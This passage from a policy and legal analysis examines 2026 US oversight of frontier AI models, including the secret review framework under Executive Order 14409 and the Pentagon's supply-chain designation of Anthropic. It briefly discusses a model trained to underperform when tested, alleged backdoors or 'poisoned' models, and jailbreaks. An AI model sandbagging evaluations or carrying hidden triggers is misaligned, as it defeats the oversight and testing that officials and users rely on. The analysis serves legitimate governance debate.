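An official may also exceed whatever the statute permits. The supply-chain law already had a defined purpose and a limited remedy when Hegseth announced a boycott that went beyond it. The *Anthropic v. DOW Summary Judgment Order* (2026) held that the designation violated that law. A statute cannot stop an official from exceeding it, but it gives a court a definite standard for judging the order, which is a reply to the sceptics. That reply has limits, because in separate litigation a divided appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's Claude models from its supply chain. The company has asked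 for reconsideration, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

A different worry is that officials would overuse a power designed for shutting models down. Officials who use an awkward power risk a loss in court and the embarrassment of explaining why a rule about foreigners cut off American customers. A lawful and convenient power removes those risks, so officials might use it against lesser dangers. Total restriction could then grow even if each order were narrower than the one in June.

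Out of Control objects to both arrangements. It considers the June order worse than an "FDA for AI", a licensing agency modelled on the US drug regulator, because a few officials took away a widely used product without warning, over concerns they neither published nor explained. But it also opposes such an agency, and predicts that Anthropic will offer one as the replacement once the export controls end. It calls on Congress to pass a statute with clear standards and transparent procedures, administered by civilian authorities.

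R Street doubts that the poor fit of export controls will protect companies for long. It argues that once an administration has used the controls this way, it and its successors can keep using them against any company that becomes inconvenient. Kessler's testimony supports this. BIS can influence the next release without sending another letter, because developers now know that it can send one. A count of formal orders would miss every model that a company delayed or restricted to avoid an order.

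How often officials used a new power would depend largely on what Congress made them do first. Rasser's proposal puts the burden of proof on the government, requires independent validation of the finding, and makes an order lapse if the agency misses its deadlines. Using the new power would therefore take more work than sending a letter from the Commerce Secretary. That would discourage trivial orders, but it would also give officials a reason to go back to sending letters, unless Congress had barred them from using letters for this purpose.

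## Legibility: who must be able to know the rule and the reasons

In August 2026 US officials took a few large companies through the government's new rules for reviewing frontier models and kept everyone else from reading them. As this case shows, an order, or the rule behind it, can be called legible only to a particular audience. The trigger, the decision and the reasons must each reach that audience early enough for it to act on them.

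| Audience | What it needs to know | What it can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, before training ends | Which capabilities or measurements bring a model under review, and how long a review can last | Plan the release, add safeguards or stay below the line |
| Developer, on receiving an order | The finding, the evidence, the legal power used and what would end the order | Repair the fault or contest the finding |
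| Customers | Which services stop, for whom, from when and for how long | Switch supplier or keep a substitute ready |
| Legislature | Which powers officials used, how often and against whom | Question the officials or amend the law |
| Court | The reasons officials had at the time, and the record behind them | Decide whether the order was lawful |
| Public | That an order exists, its general ground and its outcome | Judge the officials responsible |

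One document rarely serves all six audiences. A judge may need evidence that would be dangerous to publish, while a hospital that uses a model has little interest in test data and mostly wants to know whether the service will work in the coming days.

Legibility differs from transparency, which is how much information a government or company makes public. An agency could publish thousands of test results without ever disclosing the score at which it would act. It could also publish very little but give a judge a complete sealed file, which would make its order legible only to the court. Legibility also does not require explainable models, meaning models whose answers researchers can account for by studying their internal workings. Officials can give clear reasons for restricting a model that no researcher understands, such as its having broken into seven of ten test networks.

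The Cato Institute judged the June order by three older tests of the rule of law. People must know the rules that govern them (publicity), they must know them in time to adjust their conduct (prospectivity), and officials must stay within their powers (legality). For a developer, the first two are parts of legibility. Legality is separate, because an official can clearly explain an unlawful order. Cato adds that the government should treat like cases alike, which outsiders can check only if they know the criteria.

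### What Executive Order 14409 made public

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on voluntary testing. He had pulled an earlier draft on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the draft would have asked developers to share a model with the government for up to 90 days before release, and the final version cut that to 30.

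The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to produce a classified process for testing how well models can hack and a voluntary framework for developers. The testing process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early.

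Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them simply as a period before release. No clause limits how long the partner stage may last, so a company could follow every step and still have no date for a public launch.

Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement. Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn how its model scored but has no right to that information.

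The framework was due on 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official said on 3 August that it was complete, but the White House would not disclose what it contained or who had seen it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). On 4 August officials held staff-level meetings with industry, including Nvidia. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that the order does not require it to. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops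 developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Constantin reports that the order classifies the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework. Classification gives officials a legal reason to withhold the tests, but it doesn't cover the procedures they have also chosen to withhold, such as how a company asks for a review and who answers the request.

In a letter of 9 September led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, more than 25 organisations asked Trump to publish it. They ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but asked for the document's standards, requirements, structure and operating details. They argued that a document known only to the largest companies puts smaller and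 open-source laboratories at a disadvantage.

Officials had largely left those laboratories out of the preview, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Being left out may have hurt them less than the letter suggests, because the framework reportedly does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes the framework as hands-off towards these models. But the laboratories have to rely on news reports for this information, and would learn of any change in scope the same way.

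### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government was influencing releases before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, to a small group of trusted partners instead of the public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays a report in The Information that Altman told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. Two White House offices, those of the National Cyber Director and of science and technology policy, had raised concerns. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models. In its own announcement, however, OpenAI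 wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Whether officials approved each customer or only received a list matters a good deal to a company that was not on it.

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations took part. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, 12 days after the preview began.

The preview was narrower and shorter than the restrictions on Anthropic's models, and OpenAI knew what the government wanted, but its prospective customers knew far less. A security firm without access could not tell whether officials had rejected the firm, OpenAI had never proposed it, or nobody had thought of it, and had no published criteria to compare itself against. OpenAI objected to making such arrangements the long-term default because they keep the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

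### De Mooy's five questions

The day after the August meetings, the AI governance consultant Michelle De Mooy, who had not seen the framework, proposed a test for it in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). She accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, and asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about the process.

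The order specifies the type of capability that makes a model covered, advanced hacking, and the official who decides, but the threshold is secret. Sacks told journalists that officials intended the order only for large jumps in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not for routine new versions, but the text contains no such limit. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run finishes, whether their model will face review. At present, a company with a model somewhat weaker than Mythos would have to ask whether it is covered.

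The public knows the 30-day figure for reviews, but not when the clock starts, what justifies an extension, or whether the company may proceed if the government has not responded by day 31. De Mooy would make release the default once time runs out. She would also limit officials to five outcomes, each with written reasons: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay while they gather evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power.

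Applicants for early access cannot tell whether they qualify, because the order only hints at who should. It describes early access as a way to protect critical infrastructure, and elsewhere mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get better tools. De Mooy writes that roughly 100 organisations have early access. That figure probably refers to the US institutions that Lutnick approved for Mythos 5 on 26 June, since the GPT-5.6 preview was much smaller. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical case in which officials give one party's national committee early access before an election and refuse the other's. Nobody has reported anything of the kind, but it would be hard to detect without criteria or a public list.

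The public documents give a developer no procedure for contesting a decision it thinks is wrong, and section 5(c) rules out a lawsuit based on the order itself. De Mooy asks for a written explanation of the evidence, a specified way out of the restriction and an appeal to another authority. She calls these the minimum in every other regulated field, including export controls, but the June letter was an export control and did not meet that minimum.

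Days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to The Wall Street Journal. Until then, CAISI had given the public some information about the models it tested. Gizmodo connects the instruction with growing official concern that models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In June the public learned of both restrictions from the companies. De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided, and for prompt notice of any restriction. Several bills would require similar reporting.

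Five senators had sent the administration a longer list, of nine requests, two days before De Mooy's article appeared (U.S. Senate, 2026). Two of the requests go further than hers. In one, the senators asked how officials would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a fault that a company can repair, and a capability that is unacceptable in itself, which was what Anthropic and the government had disagreed about. In the other, they asked for the legal basis of changes that officials request informally under threat of an export control, and how the government records those requests. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

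The senators worried mainly that customers who cannot predict a shutdown would choose Chinese models. They cited the share price of one Chinese laboratory, which roughly doubled after the June order. That is better evidence of what investors expected than of what customers did. Their reasoning is still plausible, because a bank that builds a model into its payment checks takes on a risk of shutdown that it cannot estimate.

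### Whether the voluntary process is really a licence

A licence is permission to act, with a penalty for acting without it. The Center for American Progress argues that the government now runs the equivalent of a licensing system for frontier models, built up through several steps. It says the NSA determines the standard, officials influence who gets early access, the White House approved the general release of GPT-5.6, and the controls on Anthropic showed what could happen to a company that displeased the government.

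The argument also has support on the right. Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser on AI, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had created an involuntary approval system from the start, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. Law firms were more guarded. Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but pointed to the institutions it builds, and Arnold & Porter noted that it does not address what a company risks by not participating.

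Legally, the claim goes too far. Just Security explains that the president could not have created a mandatory permit without a statute, that the order invokes none, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to enforce one. OpenAI also presented its limited release as voluntary. The claim is stronger as a point about incentives. A company that releases a model against officials' wishes breaks no rule in the framework but, as Kessler's testimony implied, risks an "is informed" letter. No company has yet openly declined a review, so companies can only guess at the consequences of refusing, and a wrong guess could do them serious harm.

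An unofficial licence is also harder to understand than an official one. A licensing statute would have to state who needs a licence and what an applicant must show, and an agency would ordinarily have to give reasons for a refusal.

The administration argues that a voluntary process gets information about dangerous capabilities without the delay and bureaucracy of a licensing agency. Sacks said the 30-day period would let companies take part without postponing their releases. A voluntary system can also change quickly as models improve, and a company that finds the terms unreasonable can, at least formally, leave.

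The White House has not publicly defended keeping the framework secret, and it declined to comment when Axios asked. The best defence comes from a Semafor column. *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* suggests that the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start in learning what new models can do. A government would want to keep that knowledge private because it helps in attacking and defending computer networks. The columnist also concedes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, and suspects that officials haven't worked out much of a method to hide.

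This is a good reason to keep what the NSA learns from a model secret, but a much weaker reason to hide the procedure. The administration has been more willing to publish what companies promise. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord on internal controls, audits and outside evaluation, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December the White House announced deadlines for parts of the accord, including hiring an external auditor by the end of the year. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet those deadlines, but they have no comparable text for checking whether officials follow the framework.

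### Choosing a threshold that developers can predict

Most published thresholds for frontier models are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. De Mooy notes that the previous federal threshold was 10^26 operations, as was the one in SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth as many.

A developer can work out this number before it starts. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on), and then by six. For a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

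6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

This model would exceed both thresholds. If the developer trained it on 16 trillion tokens instead, the result would be 9.6 × 10^25, just under the American threshold, and the model would probably be almost as capable.

So the compute threshold is highly legible but only loosely related to danger. De Mooy writes that developers can get around it by arranging a training run to stay below it, using better methods to get the same ability from fewer operations, or adding abilities at little cost through further training afterwards. The threshold also cannot distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which differed only in their safeguards.

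A capability test measures something closer to what officials fear, but a developer cannot calculate the result in advance. It has to test the model during training and estimate the final result. The result also depends on how the testers run the test. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of breaking into a practice network on each independent attempt. With ten attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. If the threshold were 60 percent, the model would cross it with ten attempts but not with one. To make the rule clear to developers, an agency would therefore have to publish the number of attempts, the time allowed and the tools the model could use, along with the threshold.

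In a May letter to the White House, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) recommended that the developer, instead of the model, trigger review. A system's abilities depend on the underlying model, the software around it and the computing power available when it runs, so testing one model in isolation can miss a dangerous combination. Companies would know at once whether such a rule applied to them. However, a large developer's harmless products would face review along with its dangerous ones, and a small company with one dangerous model might escape review.

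De Mooy would combine the methods. A public measure of compute or capability would serve as a screen, so developers would know when to expect a review, and officials would then decide after a fuller assessment. They would also consider later training, any plans to release the weights, and how widely people will use the model, and they would have authority to update the criteria. This seems the best of the available designs, because a crude threshold does less damage when crossing it leads only to a review.

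Her precedent is export control, where the government has long published the threshold and kept its methods of assessment secret. For common types of encryption, US export rules have set the threshold at a key length of 56 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the work of trying them all. A software company can check its own key length and tell whether its product exceeds the threshold, without learning which codes the NSA can break.

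Chip rules work similarly. A 2023 rule multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it handles, and sets a main limit of 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, over the limit. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes the AI Diffusion Rule, since abandoned, in which BIS published controls on models as well as chips.

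The export precedent supports a published compute screen more directly than a published capability threshold, because key length and chip speed are design specifications that a manufacturer can read off a data sheet, whereas somebody has to measure a model's hacking ability by experiment. To make a capability threshold as predictable, the government would need to give developers practice tests similar to the secret ones.

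### What publication would give away

Officials can reasonably object that publishing criteria could show attackers which abilities the government considers most dangerous, and could let developers design their models to fall just below the threshold.

The second has happened with chips. After the Commerce Department restricted exports in 2022 using published measures of processing performance and connection speed, Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower connections. The department rewrote the rule a year later. Any single published number carries this risk, but officials could see the avoidance and correct the rule because the number and the products were both public.

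The government could avoid much of the difficulty by publishing the criteria for its tests and keeping their contents secret. It could publish a criterion such as "finds unknown flaws in widely used software and turns them into working attacks without human help", along with the success rate that triggers a review, but not the particular programs, flaws and networks in the test. Attackers would gain little from the criterion, since Anthropic described these abilities publicly in April. Developers could not train a model on answers they had never seen. A developer might still train a model to perform badly whenever it seemed to be under test, but hiding the criterion would not prevent that, because every developer already knows that the government tests for hacking.

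A developer might also respond by making its model worse at breaking into networks, which is what the government wants if the test is good. But if the test is poor, the developer will remove only the abilities it measures and leave equally dangerous ones, which is a reason to let outsiders examine the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes independent assessment by federally funded research centres that already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. It also proposes that the government's standards institute publish the criteria for trusted partners, and neither change would require releasing test questions.

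Some dangers are harder to describe safely. At the meeting on 3 December, officials and companies discussed recent AI discoveries in cryptography, which the government said posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Two days later Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. If an agency ordered a company to withdraw a model because it could find such weaknesses, naming the algorithm would tell attackers where to look. Even confirming that a weakness exists would help them, because people search longer for something they know is there.

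The order could still be legible to most of those who need to understand it. If the company's own model made the discovery, the agency reveals nothing new by sending the company full written reasons. A judge and a legislative committee with security clearance could read the same document in private. Customers need to know what will stop and when, and the agency can tell them without mentioning cryptography. The public could learn the model's name, the legal power, the date of the next review and the fact that a judge has the evidence. In software security, researchers similarly report a flaw to the manufacturer and publish the details after a fixed period, often 90 days. But replacing a cryptographic standard can take years, so a fixed date for disclosure might be unsafe, and someone outside the agency would have to periodically decide whether the secrecy was still necessary.

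The developer's position is worse when the evidence comes from espionage. An agency might learn from an informant that a foreign service is misusing a model, and a written explanation to the company could expose the informant. A lawyer or employee with a security clearance could perhaps hear a summary instead. If even that were too risky, the company could not answer the evidence, and only a judge or committee that saw the whole file could discover whether the informant was wrong. Executive Order 14409 provides for neither arrangement.

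## Notice and reasons in court: the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026, two federal courts decided what the government must do before calling an AI company a security risk. Both lawsuits were over the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, and the courts reached opposite results on nearly the same facts. In August, a trial judge in California held that the Pentagon should have disclosed its concerns and heard the company's answer first. In September, an appeals court in Washington found it sufficient that officials had given notice promptly and let the company object afterwards. No court ruled on the June shutdown, and only some of the reasoning in these cases applies to an order like it, because they concerned what the military buys rather than a model too dangerous for the public.

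### From a contract dispute to two designations

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told the company to lift every limit on military use and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two of its limits. It would not allow lethal autonomous warfare, because it thought Claude too unreliable, or mass surveillance of Americans, because it thought existing law did not address what AI had made possible.

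On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted his own directive, in which he announced the designation, told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, and called the decision final.

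The formal designation of Anthropic followed on 3 March. Hegseth made it under two statutes that let officials exclude a supplier from government contracts to protect information systems. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, enacted in 2010, covers the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies across federal procurement.

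| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Written findings required | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
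| Notice to the supplier | No special procedure before the decision | Notice and a chance to respond before the decision, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| Where Anthropic could sue | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, and filed both on 9 March. The California case also covered the two social media directives. In the Washington case, the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a separate designation. As Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) points out, that case was never an appeal from the California one. Neither court could overrule the other.

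### The finding of retaliation

Lin provisionally blocked the directives and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 27 August she gave final judgment without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the facts that mattered.

She began with the First Amendment, which bars officials from punishing a company for criticising them. The company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can then win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

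Lin found the motive in the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In the memorandum justifying the designation, Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, gave as one reason that the company had begun "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without saying anything publicly. It argued that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that officials acted only when it would not sign. Lin rejected this argument for several reasons. Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years, and in that time the Pentagon had granted it a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. The government's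 lawyers also now argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed.

The last of these is the most damaging to the government's case, because it means signing the clause would not have removed the supposed danger. The timing is weaker evidence, because the press coverage and the contract deadlock came in the same weeks and either could have prompted Hegseth's threat.

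Courts give the government more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that Hegseth and Trump had gone well beyond acting as a customer by banning Anthropic from every agency and telling private companies to shun it. She added that the government would have lost even under the more lenient test because it had shown no security need for measures that broad.

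### What a company must hear before the label

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking away liberty or property without due process, meaning a fair procedure. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, a company can invoke that protection over damage to its reputation only if it also lost some legal right or status. The Supreme Court found both in a 1971 case about public notices that named people as excessive drinkers and barred anyone from selling them alcohol. Lin held that officials had labelled Anthropic an adversary of the United States and taken away its right to compete for federal work.

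She took the required procedure mainly from earlier D.C. Circuit decisions about organisations that officials had named as security risks. In a 2001 case brought by an Iranian opposition group on the list of foreign terrorist organisations, the court required officials to notify an organisation before finalising such a label, disclose the unclassified material they meant to rely on, and let it reply at least in writing. The court applied similar reasoning to a business in *Ralls* (2014), after President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, to sell wind-farm projects it had bought near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it.

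On 18 August 2026, nine days before Lin ruled, the D.C. Circuit extended the rule to the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies". Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, had lost eligibility for certain government contracts and financial assistance when the Pentagon listed it. The court found that Hesai had a protected interest and that the Pentagon had not given it a proper chance to respond before listing it. But the court found no other fault, so it left Hesai on the list while officials corrected the procedure.

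These decisions allow an exception for urgency, but officials must show a specific need for it. The usual example is freezing the money of a suspected terrorist group, which could move it if warned. Lin found no such urgency here. The Pentagon decided when to install each new Claude model, and Hegseth had given himself up to six months to phase out the existing ones. Secrecy didn't prevent notice either, since the government later filed its entire record on the public docket.

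### The backdoor that did not exist

Courts also ask how likely officials are to make a mistake without hearing from the other side, and in this case they had made one. Michael's four-page memorandum contained all of the government's analysis. His main fear was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's limits. He also warned of "hidden biases or backdoors" (concealed ways into a system).

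Anthropic submitted sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector business explaining why it could not do this. Once the Pentagon installs a model, that copy does not change. Anthropic cannot see what military users type, alter the model or shut it down. It also cannot push out an update, as ordinary software makers can. Instead, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it.

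The government offered no evidence to the contrary, and it quickly changed its position. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. He did not repeat the claim in his next statement a week later. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a new model it had secretly "poisoned".

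So the company's written explanation had removed the main ground for the designation, and the Pentagon could have had that explanation before acting. This is why Lin thought prior notice would have been valuable. Hegseth might have gone ahead anyway, given how firmly he had committed himself in public, but Lin quoted *Hesai* for the rule that a court "cannot presume" a reply would have made no difference.

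The poisoning theory is harder to answer on technical grounds, because tests can miss a behaviour that a model shows only in rare conditions. Lin replied that the theory could not explain why the government had singled out one supplier, since the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the government had plenty of time for a hearing, because the worry was about models that Anthropic had not yet delivered.

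### The contract negotiator's risk assessment

Lin also found that the designation violated section 3252. The statute's definition requires an adversary who might commit sabotage or a similar act, which she read to mean covert acts. Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued about them for months.

The statute also requires a written finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Hegseth signed a document containing those words, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered an alternative. He was also supposed to tell congressional committees which milder measures the Pentagon had examined and why they would not work, but the six identical letters he sent them left this out. An obvious alternative was to use ordinary procurement rules to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The Pentagon's lawyers replied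 that this would not have addressed Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael had not raised that problem in his memorandum and that the ordinary rules appeared to cover it.

The Pentagon's regulations required the Under Secretary for Intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it while he was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He explained that his office had taken over such work for AI in a reorganisation, but nobody had changed the regulation. The breach mattered because a negotiator who has just failed to get the terms he wanted is badly placed to judge whether the other side is dangerous. An intelligence official outside the talks might have asked how the supposed backdoor would work.

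The dates also counted against the government. Michael finished the memorandum on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. On 4 March, after the designation was signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext.

Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's directive, and granted a permanent injunction against the agencies that had acted on the ban. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. But Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none.

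Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of an important tool. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that courts can review national security decisions and that a company may criticise the government. His objection would justify refusing to buy from Anthropic, which Lin allowed, but not telling contractors to cut off the company in their civilian business. The government's lawyers conceded in court that no statute authorised that.

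Those lawyers described a much narrower designation than the one Hegseth had announced. According to the law-firm summary *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they said defence contractors could keep using Claude for other work. Contractors could also use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. For weeks, contractors had been deciding whether to drop Anthropic based on a post that the government would not defend, and they learned the designation's actual scope only because the company sued.

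### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit on 11 March for a stay to suspend the section 4713 designation until the court decided the case. The judges refused on 8 April without considering who was right on the law. Mondaq explains that they accepted some of Anthropic's losses as irreparable, because the company could not recover the money from the government even if it won. But they thought this "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than keeping judges out of military purchasing during an active conflict (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). They did agree to hear the case quickly.

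On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Much depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Under section 4713, a supply-chain risk exists if any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to disrupt or manipulate how it works. Anthropic argued that neighbouring words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", limited the definition to people acting in bad faith. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority rejected this argument, holding that Anthropic, whatever its motive, manipulates Claude in the plain sense of the word by training it to refuse certain tasks.

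The majority also had a good textual argument, because Congress wrote "an adversary" in the 2010 statute and "any person" in the 2018 one. But the resulting definition is very wide, since every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, a supplier cannot tell from the text whether it is at risk and will have to guess which of its refusals officials object to.

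Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's worry in three facts taken together: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing a task, and a dispute had recently arisen over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his reasoning that, because the company was willing and able to enforce its contract terms through training, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage".

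The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could control a model after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority found the company's influence over training and future updates sufficient. This is a more serious concern than the backdoor because Anthropic openly exercises that influence. An officer planning an operation needs to know whether the software will carry out a lawful order, and is no better off if it refuses for an honourable reason.

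On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that officials considered essential, not for its views on regulating AI.

On due process, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. Section 4713 normally requires notice before the decision. But an agency head who finds that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action may delay the notice, and must then provide it as soon as practicable. Hegseth had made that finding. According to *Brief of Petitioner* (Anthropic, 2026), the company received the notice on 4 March and the written determination on 19 March. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the Pentagon later reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed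 it on 3 June. Anthropic challenged that decision too, and the court decided both challenges together.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. During argument in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she could find no evidence of malice, according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. She wrote in her dissent that Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The Clearinghouse's summary incorrectly describes her as arguing that Anthropic met the statutory definition; she argued that it did not.

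Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, it complained that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one covering every contractor, let Hegseth skip the required notice, departed from the circuit's own due process decisions, and disregarded plain evidence of retaliation. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing by the full court, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on a small sample, three major cases since 2018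 in which the circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

In California, the government appealed Lin's provisional order on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides then agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In October, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) described the permanent injunction as still in place, with no further action in the case. The section 4713 designation still binds defence contractors, so winning one of the two cases was enough for the government to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

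### Why the two courts disagreed

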